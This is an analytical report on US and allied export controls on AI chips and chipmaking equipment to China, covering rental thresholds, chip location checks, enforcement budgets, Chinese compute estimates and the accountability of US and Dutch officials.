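BIS wrote the rule to cover several ways of avoiding the threshold. Linked data centres count together if they share resources and work as a single system. The rule also applies after the original sale, so a Malaysian operator that buys chips to serve local customers and later rents them to Alibaba needs a licence for the change of use if the total passes the threshold. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

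A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s in each of ten unconnected data centres, because each site would provide about 11,060,000 TPP. The company would struggle to train one large model across all ten, but it could use them to run finished models for its customers. American officials would also have to find out who is renting the chips. A data centre operator knows the name on the contract, but may not know who is using the chips if that name belongs to a front company.

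The rule adds licence requirements for exports to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but exempts many buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the threshold.

### What location checks can show

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect illegal diversion. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department one year to impose the requirement (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose among methods that include on-site audits, company statements and electronic location checks.

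An electronic check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. China is roughly twice as far, so the chip can't be there. The answer must depend on a secret key stored in the chip. Otherwise, a smuggler could have another computer in Singapore reply in its place.

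A slow answer is much less informative, because network delays can make a nearby chip look distant. No answer could mean someone has smuggled the chip, or only that the owner has switched it off or taken it offline. The check would still help investigators, who could start with the last known buyer of a chip that stopped responding. The check can't show who is using a chip, so servers in Malaysia would pass even if Alibaba were renting all of them.

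Owners can prepare for physical audits if they know the dates. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects to the bill's call for "periodic" audits for this reason. A dishonest company that knew the schedule could move the same servers between warehouses and have inspectors count them twice, unless the inspectors recorded serial numbers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

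The Chip Security Act is in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, according to The Business Times. Neither act was law as of 9 December 2026, and the final text of the Chip Security Act may differ from the March version. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs the bill in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

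### Who does the checking?

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, of which roughly $55 million went to export enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026, 64% more than in 2025, but Congress approved about $235 million.

The bureau had fewer than 600 employees in 2024 and about a dozen export control officers abroad. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. There are few comparable public figures for partner governments, so it is hard to judge how much of the work those governments could take over.

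Checking a single large customer can take months. If each of Megaspeed's servers held eight chips, its 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 servers. An inspector who needed two minutes to check each server's serial number would take 567 hours, or about 71 eight-hour working days, not counting travel between sites. Electronic checks could take minutes, but BIS would still need local police or customs officers to look for the chips that did not respond.

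## Have the controls slowed China, and did cooperation matter?

Export controls that leak can still leave China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. It is hard to estimate how much less, because nobody can observe what China would have without the controls.

Comparing sales before and after a control can mislead, because buyers who expect the control can stockpile. Suppose Chinese factories want 100 machines a year and expect a ban at the end of the second year. They buy 150 in each of the first two years, while governments are tightening the rules, and none in the third. At the end of the third year they own 300 machines, as many as they would have had without the ban, so the ban starts to hurt them only in the fourth year.

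China was also subsidizing its chip industry before the controls began. Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, so the October 2022 rules can't explain all of its later growth.

Since then American policy has changed direction more than once, and Beijing has begun to restrict chip imports. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had already approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, so American export controls were not keeping these chips out of China.

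### Equipment: more sales, older machines

China still buys a great deal of foreign chipmaking equipment. ASML expects total sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). China accounts for about 20% of that, or roughly €9 billion. ASML's annual reports show sales to China of about €2.9 billion in 2022, when the United States introduced its controls, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. Sales to China in 2026 would therefore be about three times their 2022 level.

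American and Japanese companies had a similar experience, at least until 2024. CSIS found that the three largest American equipment makers increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. Tokyo Electron and Advantest, the two leading Japanese makers, also did better in China than in the rest of the world.

Stockpiling probably explains much of this. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch equipment maker, said Chinese factories were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Many of the machines may not yet have been installed.

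The controls affected the type of equipment China bought more than the amount. CSIS concludes that Chinese companies bought fewer advanced machines and more older ones. Some factories were also delayed. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment of the controls, reports that in February 2023 the chipmaker SMIC warned of a three-to-six-month delay at a new $7.6 billion plant because it was having trouble getting key equipment.

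Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment have grown quickly from a small base. In 2023 they supplied 9.6% by value of the equipment bought in China and 3.2% of the equipment bought worldwide. The research firm Bernstein put their share in China higher, at 15%. Nearly all of this equipment was for older generations of chips. The figures may be too low because they leave out whatever Huawei's equipment subsidiaries make for its partners.

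Lithography remains China's weakest area. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Fouquet has a reason to play down competitors, but Epoch AI also expects China to have no advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030.

### Chips: too few, and years behind

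Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table compares that output with Nvidia's in H100-equivalents.

| 2026 estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power, so its total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate, which the Hudson Institute quotes as the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 1–2% of American production. A B300 does roughly 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the top of that range is about 400,000 H100-equivalents.

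Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind and expects it to stay there until at least 2030. The practical gap is probably larger because Huawei's software is less mature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting thousands of them, but it hasn't published the network measurements that would show how well this works.

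#### Why the lack of EUV machines matters

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, has to print them with DUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Huawei can add computing power by making its chips larger, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, and assumes that 70% of them work. With the same density of defects, the share of working chips at other sizes is:

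share that work = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

That comes to about 35% of chips working at 400 square millimetres, 18% at 665 and 12% at 800. Huawei cut each piece of processor silicon in its 2026 chips from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably to get more working chips from each wafer.

#### The memory shortage

At the moment Huawei is shorter of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than of processors. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them to make millions of Ascend processors a month. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

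- 750,000 have a slower type of memory that Chinese companies can supply.
- 430,000 have foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 have Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 have HBM smuggled in 2026.

Foreign HBM therefore goes into about a third of the chips and Chinese HBM into only 16%. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of HBM before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects these to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

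Recent news supports this. Huawei said in September that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). In early December, it asked potential customers for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to find their own HBM (Peddie, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, 2026). No Chinese company was making HBM in large volumes by late November (Downing, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026), so even Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high.

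HBM is scarce everywhere, so the controls are not the only cause. Even Nvidia is considering putting less memory in a future chip. But Nvidia can bid for whatever SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, while Huawei depends on smugglers and Chinese suppliers that are just starting.

### How much computing power can China use?

Chinese developers don't depend only on Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026, adds up four sources:

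available computing power = legal imports + smuggled chips + Chinese-made chips + chips rented abroad

The figures below are in H100-equivalents. The last column adds what is known about 2026.

| Source | ChinaTalk's estimate | 90% range | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | About 110,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | Unknown |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 880,000 from Huawei |
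| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Unknown |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | About 1 million, plus the unknowns |

The estimate of 110,000 H100-equivalents for legal imports comes from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne, then stopped shipping them. In the previous quarter, China accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion of data centre revenue (凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026)). The two quarters total at most $3.3 billion, which would buy about 110,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The estimate counts each H200 as one H100-equivalent.

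At the same price, the 600,000 chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia's reported sales to China can't include most of them. If the report is right and Beijing let the chips in, they would add more computing power than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's estimate.

By the end of 2026 China could therefore have access to about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, before counting any new smuggling, new rentals or chips from other Chinese makers. Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate of 660,000 would raise that to about 4 million.

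ChinaTalk's range is probably too wide. It matches the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones, but all four estimates are unlikely to be far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a better method is to square the distance from each estimate to the end of its range, add the squares and take the square root. That gives a range of about 2.2 million to 4.0 million for the original total. This is approximate because the four ranges are lopsided.

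Two other calculations give similar results. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* started from the work that Chinese AI companies do instead of the chips they own, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The author did the work separately but calls it less precise. The other calculation can be compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1.8 million for the chips inside China. A reader's comment below the estimate cites an official Chinese speech that put the national total at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, which equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations.

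But the official numbers also have problems. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official figure of 788,000 petaflops for June 2025, so the total would have had to double in six months.

H100-equivalents are also a better measure of capacity for training models than for running finished ones, because they are based on arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but the H20 has fast memory and may run finished models better than an H100.

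ChinaTalk compares its total for China with about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which gives China access to about 14%. Nvidia alone will add 23 million in 2026. To keep a 14% share of the resulting 43 million, China would need about 6 million, or 2 million more than the sources above provide. Smuggling, rentals and smaller Chinese chipmakers would have to supply those 2 million within a year. China's computing power is growing, but its share of the world's is probably falling.

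### Models: months behind

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and they are still some months behind.

Chinese companies rarely rely on Chinese chips for training. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. In an earlier study of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, Epoch AI found that more than 90% of them had been trained on Western hardware. A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that China can do without foreign chips, and may be better evidence of how much access the controls left open.

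Network delays are unlikely to stop Chinese companies from doing large-scale training on chips abroad, although ChinaTalk suggests they would. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another, and a developer in Beijing can wait for the result. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

Chinese developers have said they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while his team used most of its own to serve customers. Such statements can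 be self-serving, because they excuse a company for being behind and support its requests for imports or subsidies. But Liang and Lin also had reasons to sound confident in front of customers and recruits.

More recently, the Beijing company Moonshot paused new subscriptions as it neared its server limit, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. American companies have run short of capacity too, so export controls may not have caused the pause. But it fits Lin's description of a shortage that affects customers and experiments first. Such a shortage may do little to the quality of a company's best model, so benchmark scores are a poor measure of how much the controls have hurt China.

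### What did cooperation add?

The best available test is to compare products that every supplier restricts with products that suppliers restricted late, unevenly or not at all.

| Product | Restrictions on sales to China | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | The Netherlands, the only source, has blocked sales since 2019 | No EUV machines in chip production, and no Chinese substitute expected before 2030 |
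| Immersion DUV lithography | The Netherlands and Japan have required licences since 2023, and for two older ASML models since 2024 | SMIC uses the machines for its most advanced processors |
| HBM | The United States has restricted it since December 2024, including HBM made in South Korea | Stockpile nearly gone, little Chinese production |
| Etching tools for stacked chips | The United States restricts Lam Research's, but Japan does not restrict Tokyo Electron's | Still available from Tokyo Electron |
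| Hybrid bonders, which join layers of silicon | None | Sales rising, and Huawei plans to use the method in AI chips by 2030 |

The controls on EUV machines are the clearest success. ASML never delivered one to a Chinese chipmaker, so China could not stockpile them. Chinese factories have had to use slower and less precise methods, and SMIC's best process has half the transistor density of TSMC's. Epoch AI expects the gap to last through 2030.

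However, EUV machines are also the hardest to copy, so China would be far behind in making them under any policy. The United States might have stopped the sales alone, since ASML depends on American components. Dutch cooperation made the ban early and reliable and avoided a legal fight. Only two governments had to cooperate because ASML was the sole supplier.

Immersion DUV machines show how a delay can weaken export controls. The Japanese and Dutch rules took effect nine to eleven months after the American ones. ASML's sales to China rose by about €4.4 billion between 2022 and 2023. The delay can't explain all of this increase, since ASML said it was mostly filling older orders for less advanced factories.

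Still, SMIC had enough foreign equipment to make a 7-nanometre processor for the phone that Huawei launched in 2023. That October, Burn Lin, a former vice president of TSMC, predicted that SMIC could reach 5 nanometres with the same machines, and according to Epoch AI it is now close. An earlier joint control could have left SMIC with fewer of these machines, but it could not have prevented the work altogether because SMIC already had some.

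Huawei wants to stack layers of circuits on top of one another, probably partly because it can still buy the hybrid bonding machines used to do so. Stacking would give it more transistors per square millimetre without EUV. The leading suppliers of these machines include Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's revenue in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

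There is little evidence on the effect of restricting servicing and components. Foreign companies could legally sell parts and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers until the United States banned this in October 2022. Chinese toolmakers' revenue and research spending then grew somewhat more slowly, though still fast. CSIS thinks the loss of foreign help is a plausible reason, but says the rush to buy foreign machines may also have reduced demand for Chinese ones. Dutch engineers can still service many machines in China, and nobody has published a comparison of factories with and without such help.

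The three largest American toolmakers also appear to have supplied a growing share of their Chinese sales from factories outside the United States. CSIS compared their sales in China with American equipment exports to China and found that sales were 1.6 times exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. If those three companies accounted for all the exports, the share they shipped from factories abroad rose from about 38% to 68%. CSIS's sources said that much of the shift began as a legal way around rules that applied only to goods leaving the United States.

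The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the strongest evidence against giving cooperation too much credit. It limits Huawei's output in 2026 more than anything else, and it comes from an American rule that covers South Korean products. South Korea had not adopted a matching control. The rule's main weakness was that the United States waited more than two years after the first chip controls to restrict HBM, and Chinese companies used the last months to stockpile it. Cooperation therefore explains more of the quality gap in Chinese chips than of the shortage in their number. This distinction may become less clear over time, because Chinese memory makers need foreign equipment to expand.

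### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to make its own advanced AI chips instead of buying them abroad. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) reports that China has sped up its efforts to build a domestic supply chain and that Chinese chips are on track to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

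The critics' strongest evidence is how Chinese companies behaved after April 2018, when the United States banned exports to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. The memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019 because it feared American controls, though no significant ones applied to it at the time. The effort occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers.

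CSIS replies that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before that. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology, and a 2015 roadmap for the *Made in China 2025* programme set targets for Chinese companies to make immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers increased their research spending rapidly both before and after the American controls.

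China also took over the solar industry and became a leader in electric cars without American export controls to push it. Within the chip industry, Bernstein judged in 2024 that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. CSIS concludes that technical difficulty predicts Chinese progress better than export controls do.

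This reply shows that China's goal of self-sufficiency came before the controls, but not that China would have pursued it as hard without them. CSIS accepts that the controls made the Chinese government and companies more eager to develop local suppliers. It compares chipmaking equipment to nuclear submarines, arguing that if China could buy them, it would copy them and keep building its own. But Chinese chip factories are businesses, and before 2018 many had little reason to choose a worse Chinese machine over a better foreign one. The controls brought Chinese toolmakers customers that subsidies alone had not.

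Remarks by ASML's two top executives in October 2026 suggest the same. Fouquet said that Chinese lithography makers lacked both drive and progress, while finance chief Roger Dassen expected the MATCH Act to speed up their development. Both can be right if Chinese factories turn to local machines only when they have to. In that case, tighter controls would speed up China's development of its own machines but leave Chinese factories with worse equipment until those machines worked, a wait that has already lasted seven years for EUV.

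TrendForce's 90% figure is weaker evidence of Chinese progress than it seems, because a country that shuts out foreign chips can reach a 90% share with very few chips of its own. In 2026 both governments were keeping Nvidia's chips out of China, Washington by banning the newest ones and Beijing by holding back the H200. Total output is a better measure of progress, and Huawei is far behind on it.

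### What did the controls cost the suppliers?

In early 2024 CSIS warned that American companies could lose the Chinese revenue that helps pay for their research, which might eventually weaken their lead. The AI boom has so far hidden any such damage. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of the total. ASML forecasts that its 2026 sales will be about 36% higher than in 2025.

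The companies would probably have sold more to China without the controls. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of H20 chips between 2024 and April 2025, when the United States stopped those sales too. But while advanced chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell to other customers what it can't sell to China.

The same applies to equipment. Dassen said in 2024 that ASML bases its long-term plans on how many wafers the world needs, not on which country makes them. If China can't make an advanced chip, a factory in Taiwan or the United States may need the machine instead. ASML's customers expect shortages until at least 2028.

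Some companies have lost business through Chinese retaliation. In May 2023, China barred operators of key infrastructure from buying Micron's memory. That August, Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower because Chinese regulators had not approved it.

If demand for AI fell, the controls would cost Nvidia and ASML more because they would find it harder to replace Chinese customers. They would also have less money for research while Chinese competitors, still supported by the state, were improving.

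## To whom do the governments answer for these controls?

Chip controls burden companies, workers and customers who mostly had no say in them, and outsiders have trouble checking the benefits. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, a 2005 article by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, sets out three requirements for holding power to account. Somebody must have the right to hold the powerful to known standards, enough information to judge whether they met those standards, and the ability to impose sanctions if they did not. A sanction here means any penalty for an official or government, such as losing a court case or a job.

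Suppose a minister promises to refuse chipmaking machines to suppliers of the Chinese army. To enforce that promise, members of parliament need to know which factories got licences, and they need the power to overturn a licence or remove the minister.

Grant and Keohane also describe two views of who should judge a government. In the delegation model, the people who gave the government its power, such as voters and legislators, should judge it. In the participation model, the people affected by its decisions should judge it, wherever they live. An engineer at ASML can help vote out the Dutch government but not the American one, though both make rules about the machines she builds.

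### American controls escape the usual checks

An American agency normally has to publish a draft of a rule and consider public comments before making it final. A company harmed by the final rule can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from the comment requirement and from this kind of court challenge. BIS can still ask for comments, and often does so after a rule has taken effect.

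The same section requires the president to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before any change to the export regulations and to explain the reasons for it. It sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no power to delay a rule, so notice given the evening before would seem to satisfy it.

Congress can learn more than the public about individual sales. The Commerce Department must keep licence applications confidential unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. But the chair or the senior minority member of a responsible committee can ask to see them. Since 2025 the department has also had to report to Congress every year on licences for blacklisted companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

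#### What the courts can still review

Changji Esquel, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, tested how much judicial review remains. The company and its parent sued after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List over forced labour. According to Justia's summary of *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), they argued that the listing violated the export control law, the department's own regulations, the ordinary law on agency procedure and the constitutional right to due process.

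Because the law rules out ordinary review, Changji asked for an emergency order on the narrower ground that the department had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Katsas (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, described the question as whether the law lets the department restrict exports to foreign companies that violate human rights. To win, Changji had to show that the department had broken a clear and mandatory limit, not just that its reading of the law was debatable. The court found no such limit and refused the order.

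FedEx lost a similar case in the same court that month. BIS can penalize a carrier for helping to ship a forbidden item even if the carrier did not know what was in the parcel, and FedEx argued that this exceeded the department's powers. Millett (2022) wrote in the court's opinion that the 2018 export control law had confirmed an authority the department had long exercised. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared such *ultra vires* claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

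A few other protections remain. A company that BIS accuses of breaking the rules can get a hearing before an administrative law judge. A company on the Entity List can ask to be removed, but the agencies that put it there decide the request. They can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. Courts can still hear constitutional claims, although judges usually defer to the government on national security.

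These limits matter most to companies that BIS restricts. When officials loosen a control, there may be nobody who can sue at all.

### The H20 and H200 sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. BIS sent the company a letter instead of issuing a public rule. The public found out when Nvidia disclosed the letter in a securities filing and warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

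Three months later, Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales. He told reporters he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the payment but had published no regulation requiring it.

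The arrangement appeared to conflict with the 2018 export control law, which forbids charging a fee in connection with an export licence application, and with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports. The ban on fees is clear enough that a company could use it even in an *ultra vires* case. But the companies best placed to sue were Nvidia and AMD, which would rather give up 15% of a sale than lose all of it. A member of the public who thought the sales dangerous would have struggled to show a court that the sales had harmed them personally.

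In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January 2026 BIS changed its licensing policy and required the chips to be shipped from the United States, and Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country, exempting those that would stay. An H200 made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer therefore had to pass through American customs, where it was subject to the tariff. This gave the charge a firmer legal basis, because the constitutional ban on export taxes does not cover import tariffs. At that rate, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026 would bring in about $600 million, if the customs value matched the sale price.

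Supporters could reasonably argue that an elected president should decide how to weigh the military risk against keeping Chinese customers on American hardware. The law leaves that judgement to the executive, and voters knew about the decision. But the 2018 law lists national security, foreign policy and the effect on the economy as factors for officials to consider, not revenue from approvals. When a government earns a quarter of each sale it allows, a legislator can't easily tell whether it approved the sale because the risk was low or because it wanted the revenue.

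### Congress's answer

The AI Overwatch Act would take part of this decision away from the president. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it soon after the H200 announcement. The version his committee approved in January 2026 would treat chips much like weapons. The Commerce Department would have to tell Congress before licensing sales of powerful chips to China and other countries of concern, and Congress would have 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution.

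The president's veto limits this power. Because the president can veto a joint resolution, Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale that the president wanted. Congress has had a similar power over major arms sales for decades and has never blocked one that way. In 2019 both houses voted against weapons sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him. The main benefit of a review period would be that legislators would learn about a licence while they could still make it politically damaging.

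A ban written into the law itself is stronger, since the president would need a new act of Congress to lift it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the bill would stop sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If that period began in December 2026, it would last until at least June 2028. But the H200 is one generation older, and BIS could still license it case by case. The bill would therefore prevent a repeat of the H200 decision with a better chip, but the H200 sales that prompted the bill could largely continue.

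Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The negotiated bill also includes it, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). It was not law as of 9 December, and the negotiators may have changed the review procedure from the January version.

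Putting the measure in the defence bill also weakens accountability. A representative who supports the chip ban but opposes another part of the bill has only one vote for the whole package, so voters can learn little from that vote about where the representative stands on chips.

### What the Netherlands leaves out of its figures

The Dutch government publishes monthly lists of export licences and an annual report to parliament. In *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the Netherlands as an international leader in transparency about such exports. The ministry has a good case for weapons, citing a ranking of small arms exporters that puts the country fourth, but the record on chipmaking machines is much worse.

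Since the first Dutch controls on DUV machines took effect in September 2023, the government has left most of ASML's sales to China out of its published data on dual-use exports. Nobody outside the government seems to have noticed for more than a year. The ministry confirmed this omission in written answers for Reuters' *Dutch government excludes most ASML sales to China* (2025). It said it has to disclose licences for items on the EU list, such as EUV machines, but not for the DUV machines on the Dutch national list.

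The Dutch report to parliament for 2023 put dual-use exports to China at €253 million, making China the sixth-largest destination, just behind Switzerland. Reuters calculated that China would have ranked first if the report had included ASML's dual-use sales. Reuters did not explain its method, and the Dutch licence requirement applied for only the last four months of that year, so the first-place ranking may depend on counting machines that did not yet need a licence.

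The figures for 2024 cover a full year of controls, and China was again sixth.

| Destination, 2024 | Reported Dutch dual-use exports (€ million) |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 4,510 |
| United States | 4,338 |
| Taiwan | 2,304 |
| United Kingdom | 1,089 |
| Switzerland | 345 |
| China | 250 |

ASML sold about €10.2 billion of goods and services to China that year. If about 42% of those sales were exports under the national rules, they would add the €4.26 billion China needs to match South Korea at the top of the table. This comparison is rough because South Korean and Taiwanese factories also buy DUV machines, so their totals would rise too. Nobody outside the government and ASML can do the calculation properly, because the company does not say which types of machine it sells in each country.

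The ministry told Reuters that readers could easily trace the figures to specific companies and so learn commercially sensitive information. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organization that monitors arms exports, replied that "it's in nobody's interest to increase the level of secrecy." He said disclosure exists because accurate knowledge of countries' military capabilities helps prevent conflict.

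The ministry's reason seems inconsistent with its own practice. It discloses EUV licences because EU law requires it, even though anyone can trace them to ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. ASML also publishes its total sales to China. A yearly total for licensed DUV exports would show how those sales divide between newer and older machines, which might help a competitor such as Nikon, but it would not reveal customers or prices.

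#### Questions the ministry will not answer

Journalists have had little more success. In August 2025 the ministry told Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch television news programme, that its monthly lists were complete, including for China. Yet its annual report says that the national chip rules carry no reporting duty like the one in EU law. Both statements can be true only if "complete" means complete for items on the EU list.

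The ministry also told Nieuwsuur that it had granted 740 dual-use licences for China in the five years to October 2025, but it counted Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as part of China. Taiwan is one of ASML's biggest markets, so the total is a very poor measure of exports to the mainland. The ministry would not say how many applications it had refused.

Nieuwsuur had also found that ASML supplied a part in 2024 to a research institute owned by CETC, a Chinese state electronics group that works for the military. The part did not need a licence. A quantum research academy in Shenzhen received a DUV machine the same year, and the journalists asked why the ministry had licensed it, given that Dutch military intelligence had warned about quantum sensing. The ministry replied that it does not comment on individual companies. The machine may not have needed a licence, because the Dutch rules cover only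 the more advanced DUV models, but Nieuwsuur could not find out whether it did without an answer from the ministry.

### What Dutch members of parliament can do

The Dutch lower house can force out a minister by passing a motion of no confidence, while the US Congress can remove a Commerce Secretary only by impeachment. The Dutch house's committee on foreign trade debates export controls every year, and the number of parliamentary documents on the subject grew from 50 in 2020 to 175 in 2024.

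The house's access to information is more limited, and the rules are again stricter for weapons than for chip machines. If the government licenses the permanent export of a complete military system worth more than €2 million to a country outside the EU, NATO and a few other close partners, it must tell the house within two weeks and explain the decision. The government reported three such sales in 2024, including radar for Singapore. The rule doesn't cover immersion DUV machines, which cost tens of millions of euros each, because they aren't military systems.

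Members do get some information in confidence. In December 2022, during talks with the United States, the Dutch government sent the lower house a public letter about chip controls with an annex that only members could read. The minister declined to describe other countries' positions because the conversations were confidential. A closed briefing followed a week later. After a newspaper reported on 12 December an agreement to restrict exports to China, members asked what the Netherlands would get in return and whether the restrictions were proportionate. The minister answered by referring them to the letter (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

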